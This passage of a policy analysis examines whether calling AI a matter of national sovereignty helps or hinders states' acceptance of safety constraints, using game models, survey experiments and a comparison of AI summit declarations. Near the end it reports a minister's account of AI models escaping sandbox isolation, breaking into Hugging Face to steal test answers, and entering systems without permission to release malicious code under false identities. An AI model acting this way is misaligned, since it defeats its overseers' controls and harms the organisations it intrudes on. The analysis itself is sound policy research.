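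A more serious difficulty concerns capability limits. Belli and Bhinder recommend open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, as "critical levers" for states that cannot build frontier models. A country can inspect and adapt such a model on its own machines, and nobody else, including a foreign supplier, can switch it off. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips, while running it takes only a few. The weights of the leading open models fit into about one terabyte. If a developer released a catastrophically dangerous model, governments would have to monitor even small clusters of chips to contain it. So the open-weight models that let a non-frontier state judge a safety constraint for itself could make capability limits, the strictest constraint,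 much harder to enforce.

### AI as the threat to sovereignty

States can also lose control of their affairs to AI itself. If a model escaped its developer's control and disabled a country's power grid, the government would lose some of the authority that talk of sovereignty aims to protect. It would lose more if powerful AI let a rival dictate terms to it. A government that takes either danger seriously has a reason to accept constraints to protect its sovereignty.

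Barnett asks whether governments that later decide to restrain AI will still be able to. Chips are spreading, and estimates of the yearly gain in training efficiency range from 3-fold to 60-fold, so any limit based on computing power becomes harder to enforce. Refusing international verification could also prevent later restraint, but Barnett classes it as reversible. Creating a catastrophically dangerous model is "almost impossible" to reverse, because no one can prove that every copy is gone. A government that wants to keep its choices open should therefore worry more about the creation of such a model than about admitting inspectors, because it can later expel them.

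The fear of another state's AI could lead to a bargain. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the United States and China could agree, before either knows who will reach superintelligence first, that the winner will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. Each would prefer a guaranteed 20% of power and resources to a 20% chance of everything. In symbols, if *u* is the value a state puts on its share,

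$$u(0.2) > 0.2\,u(1) + 0.8\,u(0),$$

which holds whenever extra power is worth less to a state the more it already has. But once one side has won, it no longer has any incentive to share, and the other side knows this in advance.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, February 2026) examines whether the United States could make such a promise believable. It calls the worst outcome "trampling", in which a country uses an overwhelming AI advantage to threaten another's survival. Patell and Guest are unsure that such an advantage is possible, but adversaries who feared it might attack first, and might risk nuclear war to preserve their sovereignty. Restraint would mean that the United States decided not to threaten them in this way even if it could, and convinced them of that decision. This would be in the United States' own interest, since a preventive war would be extremely damaging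 for Americans too.

A simple game shows why a promise is hard to believe. State A may be restrained or aggressive, and State B cannot tell which. A promises not to trample B and accepts a penalty *m* if it breaks its word. B either attacks, at a cost *c* to each side, or waits, in which case A acquires its advantage and chooses whether to use it. An aggressive A gains *V* from trampling B, less the penalty, so it keeps its promise only if

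$$m \ge V.$$

An aggressive A will also make the promise, whether or not it means to keep it, because promising avoids an attack and leaves it with at least zero, while staying silent leaves it with −*c*. B therefore can't tell from the promise alone whether A is aggressive, and has to rely on the size of the penalty for breaking it. If AI brought total dominance, *V* could be so large that a damaged reputation would matter little to A. Spending money in advance to show good faith doesn't help either, because A loses the money whether or not it later keeps its word.

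One proposal from Patell and Guest is to write respect for sovereignty into model specifications, the documents in which developers set out how a model should behave. The United States has already promised to respect other countries' sovereignty, for instance in the UN Charter. Developers could train their models to follow this principle, and institutional rules could make it harder to remove. Patell and Guest think this would send a useful signal even if Americans could get around it fairly easily. A much more ambitious version would guarantee that every American model refused to help violate another country's sovereignty.

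They doubt that anyone could provide that guarantee today. Training sometimes fails to produce the intended behaviour, and someone with access to a model's weights can easily remove that behaviour. A model that refused to help might still assist in building a successor that would help, or contribute to research that armies could use without the model. An adversary would also need to confirm that the United States had no secret models, which might require tracking large amounts of computing power inside the country. A rival would therefore want fairly intrusive external evaluation before it believed that its own sovereignty was safe.

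Patell and Guest also consider penalties that are harder to escape. The United States could house many of its AI chips in a country it has little control over and use them remotely, knowing that the host could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked. Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would now agree to give up sovereignty in such a fundamental way. They are more hopeful that several modest measures together might reassure adversaries enough to prevent a war, because adversaries are uncertain whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether the United States will gain one and whether it would abuse that advantage.

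A leading state may find it easier to accept guarantees that let it keep its lead. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers using mechanisms in AI hardware to provide "sovereignty guarantees", which would ensure that a state's AI development did not threaten other states' sovereignty, in particular by undermining their nuclear deterrents. These guarantees would still allow the balance of power to shift, so the leader could stay ahead. However, the technology could take several years to develop.

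This fear is probably the position's best argument, because it makes a constraint a direct protection of sovereignty. But it can also push governments away from constraints. Patell and Guest acknowledge that a threatened state might develop AI more recklessly to keep pace, and Barnett expects that some governments could stockpile chips if they anticipated a global limit. The fear is also about other countries' AI. Forethought, a research group, advises middle powers to demand a slowdown and, when superintelligence arrives, a design that refuses to crush them. These demands would bind the United States far more than the middle powers making them. The fear leads a state to accept limits on itself only if it expects similar limits on its rivals in return and is willing to let those rivals check its compliance.

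### A text that cautious states can sign

Negotiators can write some protections for sovereignty into the agreement itself, by limiting inspections or allowing members to leave. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* ranks preserving sovereignty above ease of verification when choosing the conditions for relaxing a limit. It recommends letting signatories withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. The fastest-built frontier data centre took about that long, so a member could leave in time to respond if a country outside the agreement began building one. Four months is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of the notice periods in 86 international agreements.

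The paper also describes a provision that might put governments off, under which an expert council would decide when AI had become safe enough to relax the limit. A government might weigh unemployment against catastrophe differently from the experts, or be more or less cautious. Such a government would see the council's authority as a limit on its sovereignty and become less likely to join. A narrower mandate, such as judging whether researchers had solved specific problems chosen in advance by the governments, would leave more of the decision to the governments.

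However, a text that everyone can sign may require nothing. The Paris Call attracted support for a common evaluation framework that its signatories have yet to design. The effect of a sovereignty clause depends on which part of a constraint it changes. A clause can make inspections more acceptable without removing them, for example by barring inspectors from copying unrelated military files. But if it lets each government decide whether an inspection is appropriate, almost nothing is left of the constraint. Both kinds of clause could appear in a treaty under "respect for national sovereignty", and a count of signatures would not distinguish them.

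It is also possible that states accept constraints mainly out of fear. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* attributes states' acceptance of nuclear inspections to a strong belief that nuclear war was an unacceptable risk, and assumes that signatories would care less about preserving sovereignty if they believed more strongly in AI risk. If so, clauses that reassure governments about their sovereignty matter most to those that are only partly convinced of the danger.

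### Where the argument could fail

The most direct evidence against this position would be a government that accepted a safety constraint, later began to describe AI as a matter of sovereignty, and then withdrew or narrowed its acceptance while its companies and rivals stayed much the same. It would also count against the position if a government made foreign developers submit to tests but protested when another country asked the same of its own, because this would show that it wanted authority over others without accepting outside constraints itself.

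If the argument from capacity is right, countries should become more willing to admit foreign evaluators as their own institutes grow. It would be weakened if countries invested in their institutes for years and still refused foreign evaluators, especially if ministers cited the national institute as the reason. Budgets and proposals are better evidence than speeches of how governments respond to the fear of domination. If governments that call foreign AI a threat to their independence mostly buy chips and train larger models, and rarely propose checks that would apply to themselves, the fear is producing rivalry.

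A treaty's negotiating drafts would show how much sovereignty clauses affect states' willingness to sign. If a group of cautious states refused to sign a treaty with inspections, refused again after negotiators added strong protections for sovereignty, and signed only after negotiators removed the inspections, the protections would have made no difference.

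## The case that interests decide and the framing follows

A simpler explanation is that a government first works out whether a safety constraint suits it, and then uses sovereignty to justify its decision. The arguments so far assume instead that describing AI as a sovereign matter changes what the government does. On the simpler explanation, ministers say that sovereignty rules out foreign testing when it would delay the country's leading company or expose military research. If the tests would fall on other countries' companies, the same ministers sign the agreement and call signing it a sovereign act. A minister may sincerely believe that inspections violate sovereignty but object only when inspections would hurt the country's interests.

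### Organized hypocrisy

The theory behind this account comes from Krasner, the political scientist quoted earlier on the four meanings of sovereignty. In his 1999 book *Sovereignty: Organized Hypocrisy*, he examined minority rights, human rights, lending to governments and the creation of new states in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. He concluded that differences in power and interests explain states' behaviour better than international norms do. He describes rulers as mainly wanting to stay in power.

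Krasner calls the gap between norms and conduct organized hypocrisy. It can last because a norm is useful even to governments that break it. A weak state can invoke non-interference against a stronger one. A strong state can invoke it at home while ignoring it abroad, and no higher authority punishes the inconsistency.

Krasner also draws on a distinction between a logic of appropriateness, in which officials ask what a government in their position ought to do, and a logic of consequences, in which they ask what an action will bring them. The case that sovereignty framing leads to refusal depends on officials following the first logic and asking who has the right to decide. In Krasner's view, they may well ask this in public, but they usually choose their answer based on the consequences.

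"AI sovereignty" is a fuzzy concept that can justify opposite policies, according to Tech Policy Press' *Which AI Sovereignty Are You Buying?*. The article points out that the United States and China both object to foreign interference in their own affairs, yet the laws of both can reach AI infrastructure on Malaysian soil. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) describes a market in which firms sell governments "sovereign" data centres, cloud services and language models. Since the term can be used both to sell a country foreign technology and to justify moving away from it, the term alone can't be deciding the policy.

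France's shift from calling for more AI regulation to proposing self-regulation for foundation models also fits this view. In between, France had gained an AI company to protect, Mistral.

This evidence has limits. Although "sovereignty" has several meanings across the world, it may have a fairly settled one in a particular country and could still influence officials there. The French case is also what people who worry about national champions would expect, and they would add that talk of sovereignty helped make Mistral a company worth protecting.

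### Restraint without sovereignty

If interests decide, we should be able to explain without mentioning sovereignty why a state would accept even a strict capability limit. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, try to do this for a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all economically relevant fields. In their model, two states each choose whether to race or pause. The choice depends on how far ahead the leader is, how much the winner gains over the loser, how bad it would be to lose control of the AI, and how uncertain it is that anyone can build superintelligence.

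In Roussel and colleagues' model, racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. They set the value of a safe win at 1 and allow the loss from a catastrophe to be greater. The risk lowers the expected value of racing by 0.15 if the loss is 1, and by 1.5 if the loss is 10, which is more than a safe win is worth.

When two governments think the cost is high enough, both pause out of self-interest. When they think it is low and they are nearly level, both race. Between these extremes, each may prefer a joint pause but fear that the other will cheat, or the leader may pause while the laggard races to overtake it. A smaller prize for winning makes a joint pause easier to sustain, as does moderate uncertainty about whether anyone can win.

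None of the four quantities is a sovereignty cost, but the winner's advantage includes the possibility that the loser becomes subordinate to the winner, which many governments would call a loss of sovereignty. The model therefore already includes the fear of domination, which may be the best reason to think sovereignty framing makes states more willing to accept constraints. Roussel and colleagues also stress that governments act on the perceived cost of losing control. A framing that kept ministers' attention on foreign suppliers could keep that perceived cost low. The model shows that a moratorium could be in a state's interest, but it takes as given the state's beliefs, which the framing might influence.

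### When sovereignty would tip the decision

A rougher calculation makes it possible to put sovereignty back in and see when it matters. Suppose that B is the harm a state avoids if the other parties comply with an agreement, p is the chance that they do, E is the economic or military loss from accepting, and S is the sovereignty cost. The state accepts if

$$pB - E - S > 0.$$

As an illustration in arbitrary units, let B = 100, p = 0.5 and E = 30. Sovereignty aside, the agreement is worth 50 − 30 = 20 to the state. The state accepts if S = 10, for a net gain of 10, but refuses if S = 30, because accepting would leave it 10 worse off.

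If better verification raises p to 0.7 and rules protecting the host keep S at 15, the state accepts, with a net gain of 70 − 30 − 15 = 25. But if p is 0.5 and E is 80, the state would lose 30 by accepting even if S were zero, so reducing S can't change its refusal. A minister might still give sovereignty as the reason, and a negotiator who believed it would waste months redesigning the inspections to reduce S.

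In its strong version, the claim that interests decide is that most real cases look like this one, or like its opposite, where the benefit is so large that the state would sign at almost any sovereignty cost. There is also a milder version, in which framing matters only for states near indifference. If sovereignty framing raises S by some amount d, it turns acceptance into refusal only where the net gain was positive but no larger than d:

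$$0 < pB - E - S \le d.$$

If the net gains from signing an agreement were spread evenly between −100 and 100 across 100 states, a framing that added 20 to each state's sovereignty cost would dissuade about ten of them from signing. Losing those ten might not matter much unless they included the United States or China.

The same condition shows how sovereignty interacts with trust. The state breaks even when

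$$p = \frac{E+S}{B},$$

so with B = 100 and E = 30, raising S from 10 to 30 raises the confidence it needs in the others from 40% to 60%. Inspections affect both sides of this. If they raise p from 0.5 to 0.7, they are worth 20 to the state, and they make it more willing to join as long as they add less than 20 to S. Negotiators who remove inspections to spare a government's sovereignty can therefore make the agreement less attractive to that same government.

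The condition also shows where people disagree. Those who think the framing hinders acceptance believe it raises S, or raises E by tying public money to a national champion. Those who think the framing helps believe it raises B, by making foreign AI look more dangerous, or raises p, by giving the state its own means of checking on others. Those who think interests decide believe that S is usually too small to matter, or that officials exaggerate it when they have other reasons to refuse.

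The model leaves out many influences, including domestic politics and bargains that link AI to trade or defence. A government may sign to be seen as a responsible power, or refuse in order to look tough. The condition also sets the value of refusal at zero. But a small state may get most of B without signing, because the others restrain their companies anyway, so it has less reason to accept than the formula implies. A state whose refusal would make the agreement fail can't count on this.

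A more awkward problem is that the argument can be circular, because anyone can explain a decision afterwards by assuming a suitable value of E. To test the claim fairly, researchers would have to estimate a state's interests from something other than its decision, such as its share of the world's AI computing power or the revenue of its AI companies. Interests are also hard to separate from framing. If Krasner's rulers want to stay in power and talk of sovereignty moves voters, then paying attention to such talk is in the rulers' interest, and the framing affects policy through the interests that were supposed to replace it as the explanation.

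### Experiments on courts and treaties

Survey experiments can test this by giving randomly chosen groups different descriptions of the same proposal. Political scientists have run several on international bodies, including the American experiments in which an argument from the national interest doubled support for leaving an organisation.

Good Authority's *The Trump administration opposes the International Criminal Court. Do Americans agree?* (2019), by the political scientist Kelebogile Zvobgo, reports a similar effect on support for joining the court, which prosecutes war crimes and crimes against humanity. The first Trump administration called the court a threat to American sovereignty. In July 2018, Zvobgo randomly assigned 1,020 American adults to read a human rights argument about joining, a national interest argument, both or neither. Support was 56% among those who read neither,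 65% after the human rights argument, 42% after the national interest argument and 48% after both.

The national interest argument lowered support by 14 points on its own, and by 17 when people also read the human rights argument. With about 255 people in each group, the margin of error on these differences is roughly nine points, so the effect is probably real but could be much smaller or larger. Half of the participants knew nothing about the court beforehand, which probably made them easier to sway. Most of those who opposed joining after reading the national interest argument cited the court's potential bias against the United States. That concern is partly about who decides and partly about unfair verdicts against Americans, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of concern about losing sovereignty.

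The five-country European experiment on court rulings, mentioned earlier, comes much closer. In early 2020, about 3,000 people in each of Denmark, France, Poland, Spain and the United Kingdom read about court cases. The researchers separately varied who won and whether a European court overruled the national one. In a case about deporting a foreigner convicted of a crime, the overruling reduced agreement with the decision by less than four percentage points, while a victory for the foreigner reduced it by 46. The overruling had no detectable effect on whether people wanted their country to keep accepting European courts' authority. Nationalists reacted no more strongly than others to the overruling, but much more strongly to the foreigner winning.

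These results favour the view that interests decide, at least for voters. People who say they object to a foreign court may mostly object to its rulings. But Europeans had lived with these courts for decades, and an international AI inspectorate would be unfamiliar to almost everyone. National security might also raise stronger sovereignty concerns than deportation does.

A British experiment supports the same conclusion. In *Defending the European Court of Human Rights*, Dinas tested arguments that might reduce hostility to the court. Information showing that the court did its job reliably increased support, while stressing Britain's position as the principal, the party that had delegated authority to the court, had less effect. People also became more favourable when they learned that Denmark supported the court and Russia opposed it. For an AI evaluator, a good record and respectable fellow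 members might reassure the public more than repeated promises that each state remains in charge.

Control over decisions still matters to some voters. *Institutional Design, Information Transmission, and Public Opinion* reports two American survey experiments on trade agreements, in which Republicans strongly favoured giving the United States a veto, while Democrats preferred equal voting rules. Much of the difference came from what respondents thought each rule implied about how much the country would benefit, how fair the agreement was and how trustworthy the negotiators were. Brutger's *At What Cost?* describes an American experiment which found that liberals disliked American dominance of international organisations because it made the organisations seem less fair. A clause protecting American control of an AI agreement could therefore win over some Republicans and put off some Democrats.

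### What people think about AI agreements

No published experiment appears to randomly vary whether people see an AI agreement described as a threat to sovereignty, or how much authority the agreement would take from their country. *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes an American experiment with messages about an AI arms race with China, but those messages concern rivalry more than outside authority.

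The nearest substitute is an experiment by Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), reported in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. In December 2025, 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States compared pairs of proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing and in war. Each proposal randomly combined an aim (safety or innovation), a source (governments or technology firms) and a level (national or international). Respondents preferred safety proposals to innovation proposals by 12 percentage points, and international proposals to national ones by about three.

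Preferences differed between countries, which the average does not show. People in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom preferred international regulation, Chinese respondents preferred national regulation, and Americans had no clear preference. Lundgren and Tallberg compare this split with research finding that public opinion on trade and the environment reflects a country's competitive position. The split fits the view that interests decide, because China and the United States have the most to lose from international limits. It would also fit the view that framing matters if citizens of those two countries hear more about national control.

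The results on military AI are harder to reconcile with a strong sovereignty reflex. Governments guard their control over armed force more closely than almost anything else, yet the preference for international regulation was strongest for military uses. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that cross-border harm is most visible in those uses. In the acceptance condition, a higher B outweighed whatever S people felt.

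But the proposals said only "international level" and didn't mention inspectors or loss of control, so respondents could easily overlook the effect on sovereignty. Before the experiment, Lundgren and Tallberg asked people whether their country should help to solve global problems even if this reduced its sovereignty. Those who agreed more strongly also had a stronger preference for international regulation of AI. This correlation doesn't show that mentioning sovereignty changes either attitude.

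Fathom, an American nonprofit that works on AI governance, surveyed 2,036 Americans in early 2026. Its report *AI Governance* found that 83% supported slowing the development of artificial general intelligence until people understood the risks better. Opinion split almost evenly when the question added international coordination. Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds* (2026) reports that support fell further, from 47% to 34%, when the question said that the United States would give up some control.

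The thirteen-point difference is the closest available measure of sovereignty cost in public opinion on AI, but it is rough. Fathom does not say that it randomly assigned respondents to the two wordings, so question order may have affected the answers. "Control" could also mean several things to an American respondent, including the country's lead over China, which belongs under E. When Fathom asked people to choose, they preferred international coordination to full American control by 49% to 41%, and Republicans were the only group to prefer American control. In May 2026, Fox News (2026) found registered voters split 51% to 49% between coordinating regulation with other countries and acting independently. Six in ten Democrats chose coordination, and six in ten Republicans chose independence.

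The partisan gap can disappear when the danger is specific. CISSM, a research centre at the University of Maryland, gave Americans arguments for and against a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons, with an international agency to enforce it. One argument against was that enemies might gain an advantage by using such weapons. Afterwards 74% supported the treaty, down from 81% in 2024. Support was 75% among Republicans and 77% among Democrats. A ban with an enforcement agency takes more authority from a state than "coordination" does, so people were not simply reacting to the amount of sovereignty at stake.

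People can also support both national ambition and international oversight. Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026), in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, surveyed 2,000 American adults in spring 2025, and 72% rated American leadership in AI at least six out of ten. When asked whom they would trust most to manage and operate very capable AI, more than half of those who picked an option other than "none of the above" chose a multinational or public-private partnership. Each extra point for American leadership raised the odds of choosing a multinational partnership over "none of the above" by about 18%, and the odds of choosing the US government by about 26%. However, "none of the above" was the most common single answer, so many people had no firm view for a campaign to overturn.

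An outside evaluator's affiliation probably matters a lot. *Public Trust in Global AI Governance Across Geopolitical Rivals* (Li, 2026) reports parallel surveys in the United States and China, in which people in both countries trusted their own government most and the rival government least. A Chinese evaluator in an American laboratory would presumably face far more public opposition than one from an international body, even if both had the same powers.

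### From voters to governments

Experiments of this kind can estimate how much public support a leader would lose by accepting a constraint, and whether opponents' wording would increase that loss. They can also show when leaders exaggerate public opposition. If ministers say that voters would never accept foreign inspectors, but voters turn out to care mainly about whether the inspections work, the ministers probably have another reason for refusing.

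These surveys can't show how officials decide. A defence ministry may know things that survey respondents don't, such as what a foreign tester would learn from a model. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people with high education, high incomes and managerial or professional jobs did not differ significantly from others in their views on national versus international regulation, but these people weren't negotiating treaties. China's government does not face competitive national elections, so public opinion has a weaker link to policy there. Respondents also read an argument only once, whereas a political campaign can repeat it for months while opponents answer it.

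Even elected governments can depart far from public opinion. Lundgren and Tallberg judge that the American approach, which emphasizes innovation and market-led governance, is less consistent with what people, including Americans, want than any other major power's approach. Zvobgo similarly points out that most Americans could support the International Criminal Court without any change in policy, because few vote on it.

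The experiments therefore fit the milder version better than the strong one. Arguments about the national interest do shift opinion, sometimes by more than ten points. The effect shrinks to a few points when researchers isolate the question of who decides, although they have done this for European courts and not for AI. A shift of that size could matter to an undecided leader. It would probably not stop a leader who feared a catastrophe from accepting constraints, or persuade one to accept them if the country's leading company stood to lose its advantage.

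### What each position predicts

A useful test would compare how the same government responds to losing authority and to losing money. Letting foreign evaluators visit a small public laboratory gives up some authority but costs almost no money, while a domestic law that delays every new model by a year costs a great deal of money but gives outsiders no authority. A government that talks a lot about sovereignty should resist the visit more if sovereignty framing drives refusal, and the law more if interests decide. If the milder version of the interests argument is right, governments' language will matter only where the other gains and losses nearly cancel out.

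| Situation | If framing makes states less willing | If framing makes states more willing | If interests decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| One state considers different texts | It refuses texts that give outsiders authority, even when they cost it little else | It signs texts that strengthen its power to regulate or to check on others | It signs texts that burden others and refuses those that burden its own companies or army, using the same language throughout |
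| A serious AI incident occurs | It blames foreign technology, builds its own and keeps its findings at home | It seeks common tests and shared warnings to regain control | It accepts more if it now expects greater harm, whatever it said about sovereignty before |
| Other states offer reciprocal terms | The offer changes little, because foreign inspectors would still come in | The offer helps a lot, because the state gains authority to inspect its rivals | The offer helps if the state gains more from restraining or observing its rivals than it loses |
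| Leading and dependent states face the same constraint | Willingness falls as sovereignty language grows stronger, among leaders and dependent states alike | Dependent states accept in order to gain a say over foreign AI, and leaders accept if they fear a rival's AI | Leaders resist limits on frontier models, while dependent states support them unless they expect to lose access to AI |

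## What summit declarations and UN debates show

Between November 2023 and November 2026, governments issued six joint texts on AI that bear on safety constraints. Four came from the AI summits at Bletchley Park, Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. The other two are the September 2026 call for control of frontier models and the declaration that French president Emmanuel Macron obtained on 9 November, which is known as both the Paris Call and the Paris Declaration. Only the New Delhi text contains the word "sovereignty". Its safety provisions are also the least demanding, and it is the only one of the six that the United States, China and Russia all endorsed.

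This pattern alone is limited evidence that sovereignty framing makes states less willing to accept safety constraints. We would expect the pattern if that were true, but a text that almost every state can sign tends to be weak whether or not it mentions sovereignty.

### The six texts compared

None of the six is a treaty. The table gives signatory counts for the dates shown, because several lists grew later.

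| Text | Sovereignty wording | Evaluation | Incident sharing | Thresholds or limits | Binding force | Signatories and notable absentees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | None, but allows for different national circumstances and laws | Makes developers responsible for safety testing | None | None | Political statement | 28 countries and the EU at the summit, including the US and China; not Russia |
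| Seoul ministers, May 2024 | None | Supports testing and cooperation between national institutes | Left to a separate statement on those institutes | Governments to work on thresholds for severe risk | Political statement | 27 countries and the EU at the summit, including the US; not China or Russia |
| Paris, February 2025 | None, but countries should own their AI transition strategies | Notes earlier voluntary commitments | None | None | Political statement | About 60 countries and organisations at the summit, including China and India; not the US or UK |
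| New Delhi, February 2026 | "while respecting national sovereignty" | No outside testing; a voluntary collection of tools and benchmarks | None | None | Explicitly voluntary | 87 countries, the EU and a UN fund (undated list), including the US, China and Russia |
| Call for Control, September 2026 | None | Mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation | Shared reporting of serious incidents | An institution that could convene states at capability thresholds, to be explored | Political appeal | 20 countries and the European Commission President (21 September); not the US, China, Russia, India, France or the UK |
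| Paris Declaration, November 2026 | None, but refers to "competent national authorities" | A common framework and independent third-party evaluation | Timely sharing, with a mechanism to be explored | No shared limits; developers to be able to shut models down | Political commitments | Nine countries and nine companies (10 November); not the US, China, Google or Meta |

The first three texts show that neither China nor the United States needs a sovereignty clause to sign. China signed at Bletchley and at Paris in 2025. The United States signed at Bletchley and Seoul under President Biden, then refused to sign the Paris statement under President Trump, even though it placed fewer demands on developers than the Seoul one. The change of president explains that reversal better than the wording does.

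Britain also refused to sign the 2025 Paris statement, but complained that it lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security. A government may therefore refuse to sign because it wants a stronger text.

Counting the word "sovereignty" also misses phrases that serve the same purpose. The Bletchley signatories, for example, allowed for approaches that differ with national circumstances and legal frameworks. A government that wanted to refuse foreign testers could have cited that passage almost as easily as a sovereignty clause.

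### The clause in the New Delhi text

The declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026) is mainly about access to AI and its benefits. It uses "voluntary" ten times, including three times in the phrase "voluntary and non-binding", and never uses "safety" or "risk". The closest it comes to a safety constraint is a paragraph on secure and trusted AI, in which the participants recognise the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures". They also recognise a Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of technical tools, benchmarks and best practices. A government could use the collection to test models itself, but no government or company has to let others test its models.

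The participants promise to "foster shared understanding, while respecting national sovereignty", on how AI could serve humanity. The sovereignty clause is oddly placed, because shared understanding hardly threatens any state's authority. Some governments may have wanted a phrase they could quote in later, more serious negotiations, or it may be a diplomatic formula that nobody thought worth opposing. The final text contains no inspections or other safety constraints for the clause to weaken. The clause could have had an effect only earlier, by discouraging someone from proposing a constraint.

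An earlier draft offers limited evidence on why the declaration includes a sovereignty clause. On 10 February 2026, nine days before the declaration's date, the secretariat of the Council of the EU sent EU delegates a revised version, *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026). It already contains the clause and all ten uses of "voluntary". It lists the countries only as "A", "B" and "C", and the other later changes are small corrections of spelling and grammar. So governments did not add the clause in a last bargain at the summit to bring in a reluctant power.

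They may have done so before 10 February, since the draft was already a revision, but it doesn't record who proposed the clause or what the earlier text said. Showing that the clause was needed to win wider support would require an earlier version without it and a government that had refused to endorse that version. It seems unlikely that the United States needed the clause, since it had signed two texts without one.

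The New Delhi declaration more plausibly attracted so many signatories because the rest of its text was weak. They include both Russia and Ukraine, and both Iran and Israel. Governments that hostile to each other will rarely agree on a document that one could use to demand entry to another's laboratories. But weakness can't fully explain why the United States signed, because it rejected the 2025 Paris statement, which was also non-binding. The New Delhi text's emphasis on industry and innovation probably made it easier to accept for an administration that disliked regulation.

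### The same governments seven months later

A better test is to follow particular governments from one text to the next. Of the twenty countries on the list that Finland's president published on 21 September, all but four (Bahrain, Moldova, South Africa and Türkiye) had endorsed the New Delhi declaration. The European Commission's president also signed the September call, and the EU had endorsed the New Delhi declaration.

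Sixteen governments promised in February to respect national sovereignty, then asked in September for outside scrutiny of frontier models. This suggests that endorsing sovereignty language does not commit a government to refusing such scrutiny. Countries that endorsed New Delhi were more likely than others to sign the September call. Sixteen of the 87 endorsers signed it (about 18%), compared with four of the other 106 UN members (about 4%).

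That difference makes it hard to argue that the clause made the governments that agreed to it much less willing to accept safety constraints. It doesn't show that the clause made any of them more willing, because governments with active AI diplomacy sign more texts of every kind, and many of the 106 probably took little part in either process.

People who believe that the framing hinders acceptance can reasonably reply that most of the sixteen did not choose the clause, and that accepting a host's wording is different from making sovereignty the centre of one's own AI policy. India, which hosted the summit and presumably had the most influence over the text, appears on neither the September nor the November list. But India may just care less about frontier risks, since it had made access to AI the theme of its summit. Most of the twenty also gave up very little by signing the call.

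The call's wording also made it easier for governments to sign. Its first demand is for companies to accept mandatory tests and give "qualified evaluators" enough access to assess risks. The text doesn't say whether those evaluators would be domestic, foreign or international, and it asks UN members only to "explore" creating an institution. A government worried about its authority could sign and still insist later that only its own institute may enter the country's laboratories.

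The November text settles that point in favour of national control. The Government of the Netherlands' version, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), commits signatories to compliance with safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities" and to oversight by those authorities. The words "or recognized" would let a government adopt a foreign or international standard without writing its own, but the decision to adopt it would remain national. The declaration does not use the word "sovereignty", but it protects what most governments mean by it more firmly than the New Delhi clause does.

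The declaration nevertheless contains real demands. It pairs national oversight with "credible, competent and independent third-party evaluation". The signatories agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository, which could hold testing methods and results. Developers commit to mechanisms that can shut down a model, including during training and internal use. Their commitment to support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators is considerably weaker than mandatory testing, because it applies only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing arrangements.

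The text on incident sharing is similarly mixed. The signatories recognise the value of agreeing on how to classify incidents and of sharing timely information about serious ones, both among governments and between companies and governments. But they promise only to explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help, so a government could keep the promise by discussing a mechanism and deciding against it.

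This list of signatories is more interesting than the one for the September call because some of these governments have AI developers of their own to consider. The signatories are Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Seven of the nine had endorsed the New Delhi declaration, and five had signed the September call. Canada is home to Cohere and France to Mistral, and both companies signed too. France's support for third-party evaluation is a shift, since three years earlier it had wanted developers of foundation models to regulate themselves. But France concedes less than it appears to, because its own authorities would keep the main say over what evaluation involves for Mistral.

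In *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, Stanciuc (2026) counts six countries and ten companies as signatories, so the lists differed even on 10 November. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, took part in the discussions, but the United States did not sign. The declaration sets no shared limits on risk, and CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that it is too weak. Removing the word "sovereignty" evidently did not lead to a capability limit.

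### What else changed between February and September

The New Delhi text differs from the two later ones in much more than one clause. India invited the whole world to a summit about development, and the declaration's seven themes reflect that. The Norwegian and Finnish leaders asked anyone who agreed with a short appeal to sign it. Macron brought together about fifty participants, including heads of companies, to discuss safety. An appeal to willing signatories can be stricter than a consensus text because those who disagree don't have to sign. Six texts from nearly as many hosts are too few to separate the effect of the wording from the effect of the invitation list.

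Serious incidents caused by AI systems over the summer had also changed the mood. Jean-Noël Barrot, the French foreign minister, describes them in *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l’intelligence artificielle* (Puel, 2026). According to his account, OpenAI models got around the protections meant to isolate them from the internet between 9 and 13 July, and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to steal the answers to the exercise they had been set. In a second series of incidents, versions of Anthropic's Claude entered a company's systems without permission and tried to release malicious code under false identities. Barrot says that France took the subject to the UN Security Council because of these incidents, and that it would be naive to assume governments know of them all.

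A UN meeting held just before the first of these incidents offers a rough comparison. The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. According to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, it drew more than 3,000 participants, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers. UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, a page from the UN's office for digital and emerging technologies, lists four areas in which the co-chairs saw convergence:

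- AI holds promise for development, provided that countries weigh its risks and build capacity as well as access.
- Persistent gaps in computing power, data and skills call for investment and cooperation.
- Human rights, and the protection of children in particular, matter throughout the life of an AI system.
- No single government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is a distinctive place to convene.

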